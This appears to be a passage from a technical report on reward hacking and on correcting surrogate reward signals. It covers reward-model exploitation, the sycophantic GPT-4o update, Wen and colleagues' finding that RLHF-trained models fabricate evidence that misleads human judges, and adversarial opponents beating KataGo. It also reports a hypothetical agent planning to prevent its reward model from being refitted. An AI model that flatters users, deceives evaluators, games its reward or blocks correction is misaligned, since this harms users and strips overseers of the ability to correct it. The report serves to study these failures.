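Training on the fixed reward model left both policies much worse than before. Hong and colleagues report an average of 38.9 for the first policy, but this may be too high, since the five scores in the same table row average only 29.2. During that training, the reward rose to nearly 1, the maximum, while accuracy on one benchmark fell from 58 to below 52 per cent. The fixed model therefore failed both tests. With the updated model, the reward stayed around 0.5 and accuracy continued to rise.

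This is the clearest difference between a fixed and an updated reward model in any of the language-model experiments, but the two did not have equal data, because the updated model kept receiving new pairs whose answers the program had checked. Training directly on the results of the program's checks worked nearly as well, with each policy scoring half a point lower. Most of the benefit over the fixed model may therefore come from reliable checks against the reference answers, and updating the reward model was one way to use them.

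The reward model's accuracy on a standard test barely changed during training, from 89.4 per cent beforehand to around 89.7 per cent, with fluctuations of less than half a point. Keeping the reward model fixed led to a collapse, while updating it led to an improvement, despite nearly the same average accuracy. The updates must therefore have changed its scores on the solutions that affected the policy's training, which the standard test did not measure. However, a language model had written all the incorrect examples from correct solutions, so none were the policy's own attempts to exploit the reward model.

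Few tasks have reference answers, so for open-ended writing developers can use a rubric, a list of weighted criteria such as "mentions the main side effects". A language model judges whether a response meets each criterion, and the weighted total becomes the reward. A fixed rubric can't cover every way a policy might exploit it. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier finding that policies learned to praise their own answers as highly relevant, which often convinced the judge.

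They therefore added criteria during training. For each prompt, a language model compared eight responses from the current policy with eight from an earlier one, and turned the differences into new criteria. This comparison can reveal a flaw that the current policy's responses share, provided the earlier policy did not have it. A second language model then graded responses on all the original human-written criteria and the new ones.

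Rezaei and colleagues report improvements of up to 8 per cent across several benchmarks over a baseline whose fixed evaluator used only the human-written rubrics. The gain over the untrained policy was as high as 25 percentage points, so most of the largest gains may come from training on rubrics at all rather than from updating them. The updates relied entirely on language models' judgement, with no new human labels. Some of the tests were more independent. These included science questions with known answers and tasks graded against a fixed set of human-written rubrics, although another language model did that grading.

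*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) used evolving rubrics to train an 8-billion-parameter model that searches the web and writes long reports. At every training step, GPT-4.1 read several of the model's reports and the sources the model had found, then wrote new criteria. Some criteria rewarded newly discovered facts, and others penalised tricks, such as copying sources word for word to make the citations look accurate. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini graded the reports. The sources gave the evaluator information beyond its memory, but no person or answer key checked its judgements during training.

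The model's average score on four benchmarks rose from 53.9 before reinforcement learning to 65.6 afterwards. This comparison does not include training with a fixed rubric, so it shows the effect of the whole training procedure, not of updating the criteria alone.

To limit the cost of grading, Shao and colleagues kept only the new criteria on which the policy's reports differed most and dropped any on which every report scored the same. This rule removes criteria that every report satisfies, which may no longer be needed, but it would also remove a criterion against copying if every report copied. Keeping that criterion would not have helped in that step, because the training algorithm compares reports on the same question, so a penalty they all share has no effect. The policy has to write at least one report without copying before the evaluator's scores can be used to train it to stop.

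## When measurements are wrong, late or too few

Most of the correction loops in the earlier sections had trustworthy measurements. A flow simulation or an answer key gave nearly the right score, and testing a bad candidate wasted only time. A loop can run as designed and still fail if the judges are biased, if the harm comes before the measurement, or if the surrogate has far more errors than anyone can measure.

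### An update that users liked

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, because the new version was sycophantic: it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, early usage and user feedback had made the problem clear. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

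OpenAI trains these models by reinforcement learning on several reward signals with different weights, including signals for correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, as well as changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

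An invented example shows how changing the weights can do this. Suppose the primary signal gives a candid answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.7, while users' ratings give them 0.4 and 0.9. If the ratings carry 30 per cent of the weight, the candid answer scores higher, at 0.82 to 0.76. Raising their weight to 50 per cent puts the flattering answer ahead, at 0.80 to 0.70.

OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update looked good, but none of its pre-launch evaluations specifically tracked sycophancy. The company also ran an A/B test, which compares the reactions of a small group of users given the new version with those of other users. The people who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because of the users' reactions, a decision it later called wrong.

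The A/B test was unlikely to catch the problem because it relied on the same kind of judgement as the new reward signal. If people tend to approve of flattery, training on their approval produces more flattery, and a test of their approval then shows an improvement. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI also blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Users can rate an answer as soon as they have read it, long before they find out whether the advice was good.

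OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations, to let behaviour problems block a launch even when the A/B results look good, and to give more weight to expert testers. Its explanation is the company's own early assessment and describes no experiment that removed one change at a time, so outsiders cannot tell how much the ratings contributed. The ratings still had some value, as OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and user feedback helped reveal the problem after the launch.

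### Refitting to a biased judgement

A judge's score for a candidate can be written as *h* = *y* + *b*, where *y* is the true score and *b* is the judge's bias. A surrogate fitted to such scores predicts *s* = *y* + *b* + *ε*, where *ε* is the surrogate's own error. Refitting on new judgements reduces *ε* but leaves *b* unchanged, so the apparent exploitation gap, *s* − *h*, shrinks towards zero while the real gap, *s* − *y*, approaches *b*. The optimiser then selects for high values of *y* + *b*, so it tends to keep candidates that the judge overrates.

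More judgements of the same kind do not reduce a bias they share. If individual judgements vary with a standard deviation of 1 and have a shared bias of 0.5, averaging a hundred of them reduces the random error to 0.1 but leaves the bias at 0.5.

Training on human feedback changes the policy's outputs, which may also make people's judgements of them less accurate. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this on two tasks. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem. Readers without a time limit had established the correct answers to the story questions, and an average of 34 tests per problem determined whether a program was correct.

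The researchers then recruited people to judge the outputs under time pressure. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes for each answer, with the story in front of them. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes for each program and could run it on their own tests.

Wen and colleagues trained the question-answering model on two reward models, one that had learned from human judgements of similar arguments and another from the general preferences of chatbot users. They rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, which imitated how the students checked code. The table shows how often the evaluators were wrong before and after this training, and how often they accepted an incorrect output.

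| Task and reward | All judgements wrong, before | All judgements wrong, after | Incorrect outputs accepted, before | Incorrect outputs accepted, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The outputs hardly became more correct, but the evaluators approved them 6 to 14 percentage points more often. In the first row, the evaluators' judgements ended up less accurate than chance. The students spent slightly longer on the programs written after training, so lack of effort does not explain this. The trained models fabricated more convincing evidence for wrong answers, and wrote incorrect programs that were harder to read but passed the students' own tests.

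Wen and colleagues did not run a correction loop, but their figures suggest what effect one would have had. Before training, evaluators in the first row rejected 59 per cent of the incorrect answers, so a reward model refitted to their judgements would have learned that such answers are usually wrong. After training, they accepted 65 per cent, so a refitted model would have learned that such answers are usually right. A majority vote would increase the error. If three evaluators each independently accept an incorrect answer with probability 0.65, the majority accepts it 72 per cent of the time.

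### What better-informed judges can repair

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that faults in the set-up produced much of this effect. During training, the reward models for the question task never received the story, so they could reward a persuasive argument but couldn't check it. The policy received only the opening of the story. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare these shortened stories with the full ones, and it judged more than 86 per cent of the shortened stories insufficient to determine the answer. When the policy couldn't work out the answer, it could increase its reward only by arguing more persuasively.

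Chandna and colleagues then reran the version with the general reward model. Under the original conditions, the reward rose during training while accuracy fell slightly, as Wen and colleagues had found. They then switched to a newer language model that could take longer inputs, so that both the policy and the reward model could be given the whole story. They also rewrote the prompts. This time, accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent.

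When Chandna and colleagues withheld the story again but kept the newer model and prompts, accuracy stayed close to chance and no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing story therefore explains why the policy did not learn to answer correctly. It does not fully explain the exploitation, which disappeared with the newer model and prompts even though the story was still missing. However, they define exploitation as accuracy falling while the reward rises, which would miss a policy that became more persuasive without becoming less accurate. They did not repeat the human study or rerun the other two versions. On the programming task, the training set-up truncated only about a third of the problem descriptions, and they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect.

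In a response published with the critique, Wen and colleagues say they left out the story deliberately to imitate judges who have no time to check a long text. They add that many developers also have to shorten inputs, and that they never rewarded or requested deception. However, they did not mention these limits in their original paper, and described the training as standard. The study is good evidence that people can become worse at judging a model trained on rewards from an evaluator that can't check its answers. It is much weaker evidence of how often ordinary RLHF has this effect.

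Both sets of experiments suggest that giving the judge the story, more time or a reliable test can repair errors that come from missing information. When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness, the outputs became more correct, and the incorrect ones misled evaluators far less often. These better-informed judgements cost more, so developers can collect fewer of them. But adding cheap labels does not remove a bias that every judge shares, and a small sample of careful judgements can at least show how large that bias is. The remedy is less certain for flattery, because a user may have all the relevant information and still prefer the flattering answer. OpenAI's planned tests for sycophancy address that bias by measuring something other than approval.

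### A plan that nobody has measured

Even a perfect judgement of an outcome can come too late to prevent harm. Suppose an AI agent can predict where a sequence of actions would lead without trying it, and chooses the sequence its reward model rates highest. Some outcomes unlike anything in the training data will probably have very high scores by accident. If the agent finds a plan that leads to one of them, it carries out the plan before people judge the result. They can then refit the reward model, but only after the harm has happened.

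The agent might also predict that people would refit the reward model if they could. A refit would make the agent abandon the plan, so the highest-scoring plan under the current reward model may include steps to prevent the refit.

The argument generously assumes that human judgements are correct, that developers keep refitting the reward model throughout training, and that the agent aims only for a high score from that model. The danger then depends on whether the agent can find effective plans it has never tried, whether the reward model overrates some harmful outcome the agent can reach, and whether the first attempt does irreversible damage.

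An agent's ability to plan matters most here. Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens only behaviour the policy has already produced, so an exploit usually shows up in the training samples, where people can label it. Sommer and Schilling's robot planner, trained inside a world model, was closer to the imagined agent, but its failed plans did no harm and became training data. The argument concerns plans whose first failure would be unacceptable, and it is based on reasoning rather than an experiment.

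One option is to have people judge plans before the agent carries them out. They need to judge only the plan the agent is about to execute, not the millions it may have considered. However, they have to predict the plan's result, and they may miss something the agent has foreseen. The students in Wen and colleagues' study could run the programs they were judging and still accepted nearly half of the incorrect ones. Advance checks are most reliable when a trustworthy simulation can show a plan's effects, as CFD does for a wing.

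Another response is to limit how far each step can go. A trust region does this in a design search, but it handles a bad step by returning to the previous point, which may be impossible once an action has changed the world. A KL penalty has a different weakness, because a small divergence can still permit a large change in behaviour. If the reference policy would choose a harmful plan once in a million times, a policy only 1 nat away can choose it about 9.5 per cent of the time. Developers could allow only plans they have approved in advance, but the agent would then be far less useful.

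They could also penalise outcomes that look unfamiliar. Recognising that an outcome is strange is easier than scoring it correctly, so this check may be harder to exploit than the reward model. But it would discourage good outcomes that are new, much as a conservative predictor lowers its scores for real improvements.

Allowing only reversible actions deals with the problem most directly, because little is then lost to a mistake beyond the time needed to undo it. But someone has to predict which actions are reversible, and a search for high-scoring plans may find actions wrongly predicted to be reversible. Several reversible steps can also add up to an irreversible result. OpenAI restored the earlier GPT-4o in about a day, but it could not undo the conversations people had already had with the sycophantic version, or anything they did on its advice.

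The argument is therefore strongest for agents that developers allow to take large, irreversible actions based on plans that no person has understood. If an agent works in small, reversible steps, a late measurement is still useful because people can correct both the reward model and the damage.

### Repairing a Go program

In the board game Go, the rules determine who has won, so the measurement is exact, and losing a game does no harm. Experiments on Go programs therefore show what happens when the only problem is having too few measurements.

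KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learned mainly by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search then examines possible continuations. More "visits" mean more search before each move, and 64 are enough for superhuman play. In this report's terms, the network is the surrogate, the result of a game is the real measurement, and the optimiser is an opponent trained to find positions the network misjudges.

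*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes training such an opponent. The opponent won 97 per cent of its games against a 2022 version of KataGo by capturing ring-shaped groups of stones. KataGo failed to recognise that these groups were in danger. The opponent was otherwise weak. Adam Gleave, who worked on the experiments, told Scientific American that he and his colleagues had beaten opponents of this kind fairly easily.

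Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, examined three repairs. KataGo's developer had made the first by starting 0.08 per cent of its training games, and later a few tenths of a per cent, from positions typical of the attack. For the second, Tseng and colleagues alternated for nine rounds between training KataGo against the latest opponent and training the opponent against the repaired KataGo. For the third, they trained a new Go program with a vision transformer instead of a convolutional network like KataGo's, in case the convolutional network was causing the weakness by concentrating on small areas of the board.

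The first two repairs worked well against opponents that KataGo had already met. It stopped losing to the original opponent, and after the nine rounds it lost only a few per cent of its games to the earlier ones. Anyone who tested it only against those opponents would have thought it was fixed. The table shows the results of training opponents against the repaired programs.

| Program | Visits per move | Opponent's win rate |
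|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023, first opponent | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023, second opponent | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds, opponent from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds, separately trained opponent | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds, same separate opponent | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

Most of these opponents used variants of the ring attack, but the one that won 91 per cent exploited an unrelated mistake, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no benefit. The opponents also took much less computing power to train than KataGo. The one that won 91 per cent needed 6 per cent as much, and the one that won 81 per cent needed less than 5 per cent.

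The repairs did make attacks harder. The separately trained opponent almost always lost once the program searched more deeply. *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that the second opponent's win rate against the December 2023 version fell from 65 to 27 per cent when KataGo used 65,536 visits. More search helps because the program looks further ahead before it relies on the network's estimate, but the other results at 65,536 visits show that it is not a complete defence.

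KataGo's developer explained the repeated failures in a discussion of *Beyond the Board*. Rings vary in size, in what lies inside them, in how firmly their stones connect and in many other ways. Ten such features with three possibilities each would give 59,049 kinds of position. These positions are rare when KataGo plays itself, so it has little data on them. An opponent who finds one or two kinds that work has little reason to look for more, so each round of repair reveals only a few of KataGo's errors. A human player who understands the basic idea can defend against all the variants about equally well, but KataGo's corrections carried over poorly from one variant to the next, much as in the thousand-candidate example with independent errors.

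In the nine-round experiment, training opponents to find KataGo's errors took 18 times as much computing power as training KataGo to resist those opponents. Tseng and colleagues therefore suggest finding ways to generate many different attacks with less computing power. They also suggest training methods that use a population of strategies or aim directly for a strategy no opponent can exploit, and defences that update the program during an attack.

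The earlier Go paper said that much more training on attack positions could plausibly make exploiting KataGo require an impractical amount of computation. The May 2024 version had received more than twice as much of this training as the version that paper tested, and an opponent still beat it in most games. Later evidence on other training methods comes from much smaller games. *GARIP* (2026) describes a form of self-play that keeps the policy close to a running average of its earlier versions. In one of these games, a freshly trained opponent won 43 per cent of the time against the resulting policy, compared with 52 and 87 per cent against policies from two similar methods. Small games have far fewer situations to cover than Go, so these results do not show whether such training would remove the weaknesses that remained in KataGo after nine rounds of repair.
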